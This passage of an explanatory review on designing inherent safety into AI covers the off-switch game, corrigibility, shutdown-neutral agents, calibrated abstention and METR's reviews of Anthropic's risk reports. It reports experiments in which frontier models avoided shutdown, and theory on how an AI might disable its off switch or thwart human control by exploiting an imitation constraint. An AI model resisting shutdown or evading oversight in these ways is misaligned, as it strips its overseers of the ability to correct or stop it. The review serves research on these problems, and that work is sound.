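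His first strategy, inherently safe design, is the same as hazard elimination, and his example is an airship that doesn't use hydrogen. For AI, he proposed using models that people can understand and excluding inputs that do not cause the outcome. For instance, a diagnostic model that relies on the brand of a hospital's scanner may fail at a hospital that uses another brand, and designers can prevent this by leaving the brand out of the inputs. With safety reserves, designers prepare for the worst plausible conditions instead of the average ones, as engineers do when they make a beam stronger than its expected load requires. Procedural safeguards include audits, training and warnings.

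The remaining strategy, "safe fail", comes closest to built-in feedback. Varshney's example is the reject option, in which a model that cannot give a confident prediction declines to give one and a person usually takes over. The response works in the right direction, because more uncertainty leads to less action. But Varshney found that the reject option can fail on unfamiliar cases, where it is most needed. A classifier (a model that sorts cases into categories) commonly measures confidence by how far a case lies from the boundary between two categories. Where training examples are scarce, the position of that boundary is largely guesswork, so an unfamiliar case can lie far from it and appear certain. Varshney recommended always sending rare combinations of features to a person, whatever the model's confidence.

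Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, added that people can take over only when they have time to examine the case. For a system that acts within milliseconds, they thought that only something like a train's dead man's switch, which stops operations in a reasonable manner, would work. They also rejected the idea that explaining a complex model afterwards makes it inherently safe, because the explanation is not the rule the model used.

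Dan Hendrycks's textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024) lists "negative feedback mechanisms" among its principles of safe design. This principle is broader than the reactor idea because it includes feedback from an added device, such as a thermostat, as well as feedback from the system's own physics, such as Doppler broadening.

Gutfraind and Bier drew more directly on nuclear engineering and other high-risk fields. They collected over 100 strategies for systems built on language models and sorted them into five groups:

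- structural designs that withstand surprises;
- detection and response;
- formal methods such as fault trees;
- defences against adversaries who adapt;
- long-term planning.

Gutfraind and Bier's example of a fail-safe is software that moves to a safe state, such as human intervention, when an anomaly occurs. Their catalogue also includes devices that quickly shut a system down and physical systems that automatically contain damage. These are safeguards that someone adds to a model, and they do not make it less dangerous as it improves. Gutfraind and Bier recommend structural and passive measures mainly for simple, low-value systems, and add detection, training and incident teams as complexity rises. They also warn that overlapping safety systems can create new kinds of failure, as happened at Three Mile Island.

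The best-known comparison is a remark by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI. When he announced his new company, Safe Superintelligence, in 2024, he told Bloomberg that by safe he meant "safe like nuclear safety", as Xataka On's *Ilya Sutskever's New AI Company Has a Clear Goal* and GZERO Media reported. He contrasted this with "trust and safety", internet companies' term for their work against abuse and harmful content. According to CTech, he hoped for engineering breakthroughs that would build safety into the system, rather than adding protections while it runs, but gave few details.

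The remark does not make clear which kind of nuclear safety Sutskever had in mind, and power reactors rely heavily on engineered safeguards as well as on built-in feedback. In an interview a year earlier, he had compared controlling a superintelligent system to controlling a reactor so that it does not melt down, according to the commentary *Ilya Sutskever’s thoughts on AI safety (July 2023)*. That comparison emphasizes control, which in a reactor depends largely on rods and operators.

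### Whether errors become more coherent as models improve

None of this work measures whether existing models have a positive or negative coefficient, but the way models fail is relevant evidence. If a model consistently pursued the wrong goal, its mistakes would all push in the same direction, so it could do more damage as it became more capable. A model that made random mistakes would often undo its own progress.

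Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested which of these patterns becomes more common. They divided a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose a model answers one multiple-choice question thirty times. The error is all bias if it picks the same wrong option every time, but much of the error is variance if it switches between options. The main analysis uses KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Bias is the divergence between the correct answer and the model's average prediction, and variance is the average divergence between the average prediction and the individual ones. "Error-incoherence" is variance as a share of total error, and it runs from 0, when all errors are consistent, to 1, when none are.

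The researchers usually took at least thirty samples per question. They used science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs that unit tests could check, and questions about how an AI system would behave in risky situations. The models were Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family, all from 2025 and weaker than today's best.

Errors became less coherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This could be partly because harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts longer than the median were much less coherent than the shorter ones, even though they were about as accurate.

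The effect of model size was less clear. The researchers grouped general-knowledge questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model they tested (32 billion parameters) reasoned about them. On easy questions, larger models' errors were more coherent. On the hardest questions, larger models' errors tended to be less coherent, though this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a method that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance, which means they learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

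Incoherence can rise while error falls, because it measures the share of error that comes from variance. Suppose a small model has an error of 0.40, made up of 0.20 bias and 0.20 variance, and a larger one has an error of 0.20, made up of 0.05 bias and 0.15 variance. The larger model has less of both kinds of error, but its incoherence is 75 per cent rather than 50. In the study too, larger models were more accurate overall.

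Incoherence could still limit one kind of harm, because a long harmful plan needs many steps to go right. If each step succeeded 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a hundred-step plan would succeed about 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per step, it would succeed about 90 per cent of the time. Incoherence also spoils useful work, so developers have a strong reason to remove it. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. They note that averaging is impractical for an agent whose actions are irreversible, but expect other kinds of error correction to help as well. Because developers are working to remove incoherence, it does not meet the condition of resisting override.

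The study also leaves out the most worrying case, in which the training objective itself is wrong. Its main tasks had well-defined correct answers, so the objective matched what people wanted reasonably well. Hägele and colleagues worry that bias from a wrong objective would dominate as systems become more capable and their other errors shrink. They forecast that AI failures will sometimes resemble industrial accidents instead of the steady pursuit of a bad goal. Even if they are right about how systems tend to fail, an unpredictable mistake by a system that controls more money or machinery can still do more damage than the same mistake by a weaker one.

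### Limited capability as a reason for low risk

Assessments of the strongest models provide more direct evidence. In October 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agrees with the claim as a best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training.

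The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if one existed. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

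Limited capability is a good reason for confidence while it lasts, because the model's tendency to misbehave hardly matters. If a model could do at most $1,000 of damage per task, the expected harm per task could not exceed $1,000 even if the model misbehaved every time. If it could do $1 million of damage, it would have to misbehave in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks to keep the expected harm below $1,000. To be about 95 per cent confident of that, a tester would need about 3,000 trials without a harmful action. At $100 million, the tester would need about 300,000 trials. The trials would also have to resemble real use, which is doubtful if the model detects that it is probably being tested.

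These figures are invented, but the models' capacity is growing. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find an upper limit to the model's abilities, but could not establish one. The model solved some tasks that every public model METR had tested before had failed. It still misread subtle instructions at times and made poor choices in open-ended research, and METR thought it probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

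By November the margin looked smaller. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again supported the conclusion that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but METR considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

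As capacity grows, the case for low risk has to rest more on tendency, and Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has improved the model's behaviour in general or only taught it to do well on those tests. A negative coefficient would require tendency to fall at least as fast as capacity rises, and nobody has shown that it does, so it is safer to assume that the coefficient is positive by default.

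## Deferring to humans while uncertain about the goal

One proposal for building safety into an AI system relies on the system being uncertain about what people want. This uncertainty gives it a reason to defer to humans, meaning to leave decisions to them, including whether to switch it off, because their decisions carry information it lacks. If the argument holds, deference would come from how the system makes choices and would grow stronger as its uncertainty increased.

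### The off-switch game

An AI with a fixed goal usually cannot achieve it once it is switched off, so it has an incentive to disable its off switch, even if nobody gave it a wish to survive. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, puts it as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-authored, examines what changes if the AI's goal is to give a human what she wants, but the AI doesn't know exactly what that is.

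In their game the AI is considering one action. Its value to the human is U, which may be positive or negative. The human knows U and the AI does not. The AI moves first and has three options:

- act at once, bypassing the human, which yields U;
- switch itself off, which yields 0;
- propose the action and wait, so that the human either approves it (U) or switches the AI off (0).

Acting is worth E[U], the average of U over everything the AI considers possible. Without the human, the AI can therefore get max(E[U], 0), the better of acting and switching off. If it waits for a human who never errs, she approves the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. In each case the AI ends up with whichever is larger, U or 0, so waiting is worth the average of that:

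E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The inequality holds because max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, so its average is at least 0 and at least the average of U. Waiting is strictly better whenever the AI thinks U could be either positive or negative. A fairly confident AI still gains by waiting, but it gains less.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells an example of Russell's. An AI assistant could book an expensive hotel for its user, Alice. It thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks, Alice approves in 60 per cent of cases, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

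The result depends on the AI treating the human's decision as evidence. If the switch were triggered at random, for example by lightning, waiting would yield a mixture of U and 0, which could never be better than the higher of the two.

### When the human can be wrong

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise, and the human makes the wrong decision with probability e in either case. The options are then worth:

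acting: 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

waiting: 10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10p − 10e

switching off: 0

Waiting beats switching off when p is greater than e, and beats acting when p is less than 1 − e. The AI therefore defers only while p lies between e and 1 − e, which means only while the human is less likely to be wrong than the AI's own best guess. If the human errs one time in ten, the values are:

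| Probability that the action is good | Acting | Waiting | Switching off | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −9 | −0.5 | 0 | Switch off |
| 0.60 | 2 | 5 | 0 | Wait |
| 0.90 | 8 | 8 | 0 | Act or wait |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 8.9 | 0 | Act |

If the bad outcome were −1,000 instead of −10, then at p = 0.99 acting would be worth −0.1 and waiting about 7.9. The AI would keep deferring until p reached about 0.999. An AI built this way would be most careful where mistakes would do the most harm, provided it recognised that the outcome could be that bad.

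Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also studied a human who errs mostly when little is at stake. They assumed that the AI's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and found

incentive to wait = σ² × responsiveness − |μ| × chance of being overruled

Responsiveness is how much the human's chance of approving rises, on average, when the action becomes slightly better. The first term makes deferring more valuable the more uncertain the AI is, as long as the human's decisions track what is good for her. The second term is what is lost by letting someone overrule a guess that is probably right. Their example of when not to wait is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the task is clear and the passenger cannot judge the driving. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg et al., 2017) extended the analysis to any beliefs and any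 pattern of human error, and showed that the AI's choice always depends on five statistics.

### What happens as the AI learns

Uncertainty makes the AI defer, as it should, but learning reduces uncertainty. Suppose the AI starts at p = 0.5 and then gets independent clues about what the human wants, each right 90 per cent of the time. One favourable clue raises p to 0.9, the edge of the range in which the AI defers. A second raises it to about 0.988, and the AI acts without asking. A more capable system can find more clues and use them better, so it stops deferring sooner.

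This does no harm on average if the AI's confidence is justified. At p = 0.99, acting is worth 9.8 to the human on average, and waiting is worth 8.9. But if the AI believes that p is 0.99 when it is actually 0.5, it will still act, even though acting is then worth 0 and waiting is worth 4.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that an AI uncertain about its goal has a reason to learn more about that goal, which is different from having a reason to let people correct it. Once the AI has learned all it can, a human reaching for the off switch tells it nothing new, and it has the same reason to resist as an AI with a fixed goal. Yudkowsky calls this the problem of fully updated deference. If the designers made a mistake in how the AI interprets evidence, it will settle on the wrong goal, and further learning will not correct this.

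Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation. In their game, the human's decision is the AI's only source of information about U. If the AI had other sources, it might disable its switch, learn what it needs and only then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on where the AI can get information and on its calibration, meaning how well its confidence matches how often it is right.

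Russell replies to Yudkowsky that a suitable prior preserves some uncertainty. A prior is the set of probabilities the AI has before it sees any evidence. If the prior gives every possible goal some chance of being the right one, a limited amount of imperfect evidence can never make the AI completely certain.

That is correct, but some uncertainty may not be enough. In the example above, the AI stops deferring at 90 per cent confidence. For the AI to keep deferring, its doubt would have to stay above the human's error rate, and designers could ensure that only by making it learn less from evidence than it should. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an AI produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that excess uncertainty reduces that value more when the AI has more actions to choose from. Developers would therefore be under pressure to remove the doubt that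 makes the system defer.

### When the AI's beliefs are wrong

An AI can also be uncertain about its goal but wrongly rule out the truth. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes a game in which the AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The human knows which and can advise the AI. In 10 per cent of cases, however, a programmer has got a sign wrong, and the AI takes the −50 for +54. The risky action then looks better to the AI than the safe one whatever the human advises, because the AI thinks it is worth either 2 or 54 and doesn't consider that it could be worth −50.

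In 5 per cent of all games, the faulty AI takes the risky action when the true value is −50. Averaged over all games, this is a loss of 2.5, more than the 2 that anyone can gain from the game. Adding a shutdown button does not help, because the faulty AI has no reason to obey it.

Carey then supposed that the programmers had hard-coded the AI to obey the shutdown instruction. The game's expected value was then 0.9 with a sensible human. But when the AI could avoid the situation in which the button worked, the faulty version did so, and the expected loss returned. Carey concluded that the shutdown mechanism should be a small module, simple enough to verify, that works even if much of the rest of the system is wrong. Such a module would be an engineered safeguard, more like a scram than Doppler broadening.

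Neth shows that deference can fail without any programming error. Suppose the assistant is now more confident about the hotel and thinks its value to Alice lies between −10 and 90. Booking outright is worth 40 and asking a perfectly reliable Alice is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If her answer misleads the assistant with probability ε, because it mishears her or she is deceiving herself, asking is worth

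0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

This falls below 40 when ε is above about 1.2 per cent. At 2 per cent the assistant would book the hotel whatever Alice said, so even an AI that takes human instructions into account may disobey them.

Neth also questions whether every AI would listen to humans. The proof assumes the AI maximises expected value and is certain it will update its beliefs correctly. Correct updating is computationally intractable in general, and an AI designed to give extra weight to the worst case may avoid information that could mislead it.

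These results weaken Russell's reply. The off-switch game was meant to spare designers from writing down exactly what people want. But if people's answers can mislead the AI, whether it defers depends on its prior, and Neth thinks a correct prior is presumably as hard to specify as a correct goal.

### When the AI knows something the human does not

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped that assumption and found that an AI may have reason not to defer to a human, even one who reasons perfectly and wants the same outcome as the AI.

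In their example a human wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The AI knows only whether the code for the job is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
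| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, the human's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, which gives an average result of (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1. The pair does better if the AI runs legacy code at once and asks only about modern code, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The AI uses what it knows to avoid a refusal that would usually be a mistake.

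Garber and colleagues prove that an AI loses nothing by always deferring to a human who knows everything it knows. The AI never needs to defer if the human knows nothing that it doesn't. A more capable AI is likely to move closer to the second case, because it can read more and work faster than its human supervisors.

Between these extremes, giving the human more information, or the AI less, can make the AI defer less often, though either change might be expected to make it defer more. Letting them exchange short messages can have the same effect. Whether the AI defers more or less after such a change depends on what each of them knows, much as the effect of steam in the Chernobyl reactor depended on the state of its core. The result also assumes that asking the human has no drawback. If asking took up the human's time, the AI would have another reason to act without doing so.

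### Making deference a goal in itself

An AI could instead defer even when it is sure it knows better. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) compares this to a doctor who is confident that a patient should have an anaesthetic and expects the patient to refuse, but must still ask for consent.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) formalizes this idea by giving the AI five separate scores, in order of priority: deferring, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The weights are far enough apart that success at the task can never make up for acting without permission. For instance, if the earlier example added 100 points for waiting and subtracted 100 for acting, then at p = 0.99 waiting would be worth 108.9 and acting −90.2. The AI's deference doesn't weaken as it learns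 and becomes more confident, or strengthen when it is more uncertain, so it is a fixed priority rather than a feedback.

Nayebi proves that an AI following this design always waits when it makes a single decision, even if the human is imperfect or poorly informed. If the AI has learned the scores imperfectly, its chance of failure grows in proportion to the errors in those scores.

The guarantee for tasks with many steps is much weaker. It requires each safety margin to be larger than 2Bγ/(1 − γ), where B is the largest possible score per step and γ is the discount factor (the weight the AI gives to a reward one step later). The smallest margin is always less than a quarter of B, so γ has to be below 1/9. An AI that discounts the future so steeply would be of little use for long projects. The bound on failure also grows quickly with the length of the task. With γ at 0.1, ten steps multiply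 the error by about 1.1 billion, so the bound is useful only if the scores are almost perfect.

How well deference works also depends on the human supervisor. Nayebi's proof that humans benefit assumes what *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) calls vigilance, meaning that the human asks for shutdown whenever letting the AI continue would do more harm than good on average. An obedient AI with an inattentive supervisor can still cause a disaster. Someone could also tamper with the system, and Nayebi proves that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary modified AI will ever break the rules, although checking its behaviour over a limited number of steps is feasible.

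Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, instead proposes a safety layer that cancels an AI's incentive to resist changes to its goals. The proofs cover a large set of "non-hostile universes", and Holtman warns that strong enough forces in a hostile one could break the layer.

### Agents that want to be switched off

Another way to stop an AI from resisting shutdown is to make shutdown its goal. People would let it reach that goal only in return for useful work. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) points out that such an agent will switch itself off immediately if it can. Its developers therefore have to keep the switch out of its reach until the work is done.

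An AI that seeks its own shutdown is attractive because, if it became capable enough to break through its restrictions, it would use that ability to shut down. This response gets stronger as the AI becomes more capable, whereas deference based on uncertainty does not. But Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, point out that the AI might misbehave on purpose so that people switch it off. It might also do serious harm to make sure that nobody could ever switch it on again.

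A compromise called utility indifference compensates the AI so that it values shutting down exactly as much as carrying on. Carey found this brittle. The AI accepts shutdown if avoiding the button would leave it slightly worse off, but it avoids shutdown if it can gain a little by using the button's parts for something else. An indifferent AI also has no reason to keep the button working.

### Agents that are neutral about when they stop

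The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved in *The shutdown problem* (2024) that agents meeting some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button, even when they must give up something they value to do so. One condition is that the agent can compare any two outcomes, either preferring one or being exactly indifferent. Thornley proposes dropping that condition. The agent would still rank outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time, but would have no preference between a shorter run and a longer one.

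Thornley and colleagues define preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one option if it always chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random. They tested the idea on simple agents that collect coins in small grids. In each grid the agent can press a button that delays shutdown and gives it time to reach more coins. The agent plays the same grid many times without remembering earlier rounds, and its reward in round i is

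reward = λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here c is the value of the coins the agent collects, m is the most it could have collected in a run of the chosen length, N is the number of times it has already chosen that length, k is the number of lengths available and λ is a number below 1, such as 0.9. Suppose there are two lengths and the agent chose the short one in both of the first two rounds. In round three, choosing the short run multiplies its reward by 0.9, and choosing the long run multiplies it by 1/0.9, or about 1.11. The agent therefore gets more reward by balancing the two lengths, and since it cannot remember its earlier choices, its best strategy is to choose at random.

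Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, used this reward to train neural networks and language models, then tested them on tasks not seen in training. They measured usefulness as the share of coins the agent collected out of those available at its chosen run length, and neutrality by how evenly it chose between lengths. With two lengths, an even split scores 1 and a 90–10 split scores about 0.47. The grid agents scored about 0.75 on both measures and were 11 to 18 per cent more useful than agents trained with an ordinary reward. A language model that chose between written options scored 1.0 for usefulness and 0.96 for neutrality.

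A real system that chose at random whether to resist shutdown would be alarming. Thornley answers that outside these grids an agent can rarely be sure how long it will run, and that under further plausible conditions it would treat the chance of each length as fixed. Suppose a task is worth 10 if the agent runs briefly and 20 if it runs for longer, and both are equally likely. The agent could block its off switch, which would make the long run almost certain but reduce the task's value by 1. An ordinary agent would block it, because that raises the average from 15 to nearly 19. A neutral agent compares the results for each length separately. Blocking the switch lowers them from 10 and 20 to 9 and 19, so the neutral agent leaves the switch alone.

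A later post on the same project, *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, reports experiments with two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In some tests, which were unlike anything in training, the models could pay to influence when shutdown happened. Before training, Qwen's average probability of paying was 0.62 and Llama's was 0.42. Training cut these figures to 0.30 and 0.23. Paying was the most likely choice on more than half of the prompts before training, and almost never afterwards. The improvement is large, but a fully neutral agent would never pay. A model with a 23 per cent chance of paying each time would have about a 93 per cent chance of paying at least once in ten independent choices.

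Neutrality also makes agents perform worse, as Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. In one of Cullen and colleagues' grids, an agent can collect a coin worth 2 in a short run or one worth 4 in a long run. An ordinary agent always takes the 4, while a neutral agent chooses between them at random and averages 3. If the second coin were worth 100, the neutral agent would average 51 and the ordinary one 100, yet both would get the maximum score for usefulness. Thorstad calls such losses a "safety tax" and says they can be arbitrarily large. An agent that treated the chance of each length as fixed would stop choosing at random, but there would still be a safety tax because it would make no effort to prevent a crash that would end its work early.

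In reactor terms, neutrality about shutdown resembles hazard elimination more than feedback. It removes a motive for resisting shutdown, but it does not make a dangerous agent do less as its capability grows, so a person still has to notice the danger and shut the agent down.

### Whether current models resist shutdown

Thorstad doubts that resistance to shutdown is as hard to avoid as Thornley's theorems suggest. An agent that cares at all about what people want would take an urgent request to shut down as evidence that continuing could be disastrous. The off-switch game uses the same reasoning, but it again requires the AI to interpret the evidence correctly.

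Thorstad also reviews the most comprehensive experiment on the question, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. They gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When the researchers told the models to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated shutdown avoidance in three leading models by explaining how to comply.

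Thorstad interprets this mostly as confusion over conflicting instructions, and none of the tasks involved serious harm. The experiment tested 2025 models and did not measure their uncertainty about what people wanted, so it provides little evidence about whether such uncertainty makes a model defer. It does show that rewording a prompt could change whether a model allowed shutdown, and a safeguard that depends on wording is easy to override.

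## Acting less when predictions are uncertain

In the off-switch game, an AI defers because it is uncertain about what people want. Other proposals use uncertainty about facts, such as whether an answer is right, what an action will lead to, or whether a high score reflects good work. The system does less as this uncertainty grows, so the feedback is negative, as a safety feedback should be. This helps only if the system is more uncertain when it is more likely to be wrong.

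### Scoring that makes "I don't know" worthwhile

The simplest way to do less is to abstain by answering "I don't know", as in Varshney's reject option. Whether a model gains by abstaining depends on the scoring. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1. If the model is right with probability p, answering is worth on average

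p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so t is the confidence above which answering raises the expected score. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. The expected score for answering is then 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points at 80 per cent confidence, and 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points at 60 per cent.

The rule comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech. (The paper prints the penalty at t = 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3.) The paper argues that hallucinations, which are plausible falsehoods that a model presents as fact, persist partly because most tests in effect set t to 0, so a wrong answer scores the same as a blank. On such a test, a model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring a point, while answering "I don't know" always scores zero.

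Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than it gave a fair answer containing falsehoods. Developers compete on such benchmarks, so they have a reason to train models that guess. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. A later version of the paper, published in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), reports that the problem persists even in state-of-the-art models.

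As in the off-switch game, the threshold for acting can rise when failure would do more harm. If success gains g and failure loses h, acting is worthwhile on average only when the probability of success, p, is greater than h/(g + h). If the loss is nine times the gain, the threshold is 90 per cent. Kalai and colleagues consider penalties that match real harm ideal but impractical, because the harm depends on the task and the user. They propose instead stating a threshold in each test question, so that a single model can learn to respond to different thresholds.

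### What training does to calibration

A threshold works only if the model's confidence is well calibrated. Suppose a model is right 60 per cent of the time when its confidence is 80 per cent. At t = 0.75, it will answer these questions when it should abstain, and lose an average of 0.6 points on each.

Pretraining tends to produce good calibration. If a model were consistently overconfident, lowering its probabilities would reduce its prediction error, so training tends to correct the overconfidence. Kalai and colleagues reproduce charts of GPT-4's answers to multiple-choice questions, which show that its probabilities closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning and matched it less closely afterwards.

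Even a calibrated model makes mistakes if it always answers. No pattern links people to their birthdays, so a model can only memorise them. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in its training data appear just once, the paper's theory predicts it will get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong after pretraining. But *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the research, says hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

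Post-training still damages calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (September 2026) concludes that instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback do this even when they improve accuracy, because developers generally don't measure calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reviews evidence that one cause is reward models, which often score confident answers higher whether or not they are correct.

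Training models to reason at length can make them abstain less. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 leading models of the time on questions that had no known answer, rested on a false premise or left out necessary information. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining, and reasoning training reduced abstention by 24 per cent on average, even in mathematics and science.

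Changing the reward can reverse some of this. One option is the Brier score, which penalises the square of the gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). For a model that is right 60 per cent of the time, the average penalty is

stating 100 per cent: 0.6 × 0² + 0.4 × 1² = 0.40

stating 60 per cent: 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24

so honesty about its confidence earns the better score. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compared several rewards on three small models. Rewarding only correct answers produced the most overconfidence, while rewards based on the Brier score produced good calibration. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) improved calibration on 16 benchmarks by first training models on confidence levels derived from their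 own repeated attempts. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a moderate reward for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance.

Developers can therefore train a model to abstain when it should. But they can also undo this by rewarding only accuracy again, and the benchmarks give them a reason to.

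### An agent that plans for the worst plausible case

A single probability can hide the fact that one plausible theory predicts disaster. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that avoids this by considering many world models, each of which predicts how the world will respond to the agent's actions. The agent assigns each model a probability based on the evidence so far. Starting with the most probable, it keeps models until their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold, β, such as 95 per cent. It then judges each plan by the lowest reward any of these models predicts, and picks the plan whose lowest reward is highest.

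An invented case shows the effect, using the chance of harm in place of reward:

| World model | Weight | Chance of harm | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.0016 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.0100 |
| Average over all three | | | 0.0125 |

Suppose the agent may act only if the chance of harm is below 0.05. An agent that uses the average estimate, 0.0125, acts. One that considers every model with a weight above 0.01 has to use model C's estimate of 0.5, so it does not act. If new evidence cuts C's weight to 0.001, the agent ignores C, the highest remaining estimate is 0.02, and the agent acts. Setting β at 0.99 gives the same results. Models A and B at first cover only 98 per cent of the weight, so the agent has to include C, but after the new evidence they cover 99.9 per cent and it can leave C out.

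The agent also avoids dangers that its designers never thought of. Take any event that has never happened, and imagine a world model that matches reality until the event occurs and predicts zero reward for ever afterwards. No evidence so far can count against this model relative to the true one, because the two have made identical predictions. If β is high enough, the agent keeps the gloomy model in its set, so any plan that would cause the event has a worst-case value of zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of the agent never being the first to cause the event is at least

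1 − (1 − β)/w

where w is the gloomy model's weight at the start. If w is one in a million, a 99 per cent guarantee requires 1 − β to be no more than one in a hundred million. The proof also assumes that the true world is among the agent's models and that recognising the event doesn't take too much computation.

Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, either a human or a policy already known to be safe. The agent lets the mentor decide when the mentor might do much better, or when every plan has a worst-case value of zero. Over time, the agent performs at least as well as the mentor and almost stops asking for help. The guarantee does not cover the mentor's own actions, so the mentor has to be trustworthy.

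In this design, unfamiliarity itself makes the system cautious, as a safety feedback should. But the calculations are intractable unless the set of world models is very simple. Cohen and Hutter hope that practical approximations will preserve the results.

Uncertainty can loosen a safeguard instead of tightening it if designers require an agent to stay close to a model that imitates trusted humans. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) shows that the agent can satisfy this requirement and still thwart human control by waiting for an unprecedented event. The imitator then cannot predict confidently what a human would do, so it assigns some probability to many different actions. The agent can choose a harmful one without departing far from the imitator.

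### A bound on the probability of harm

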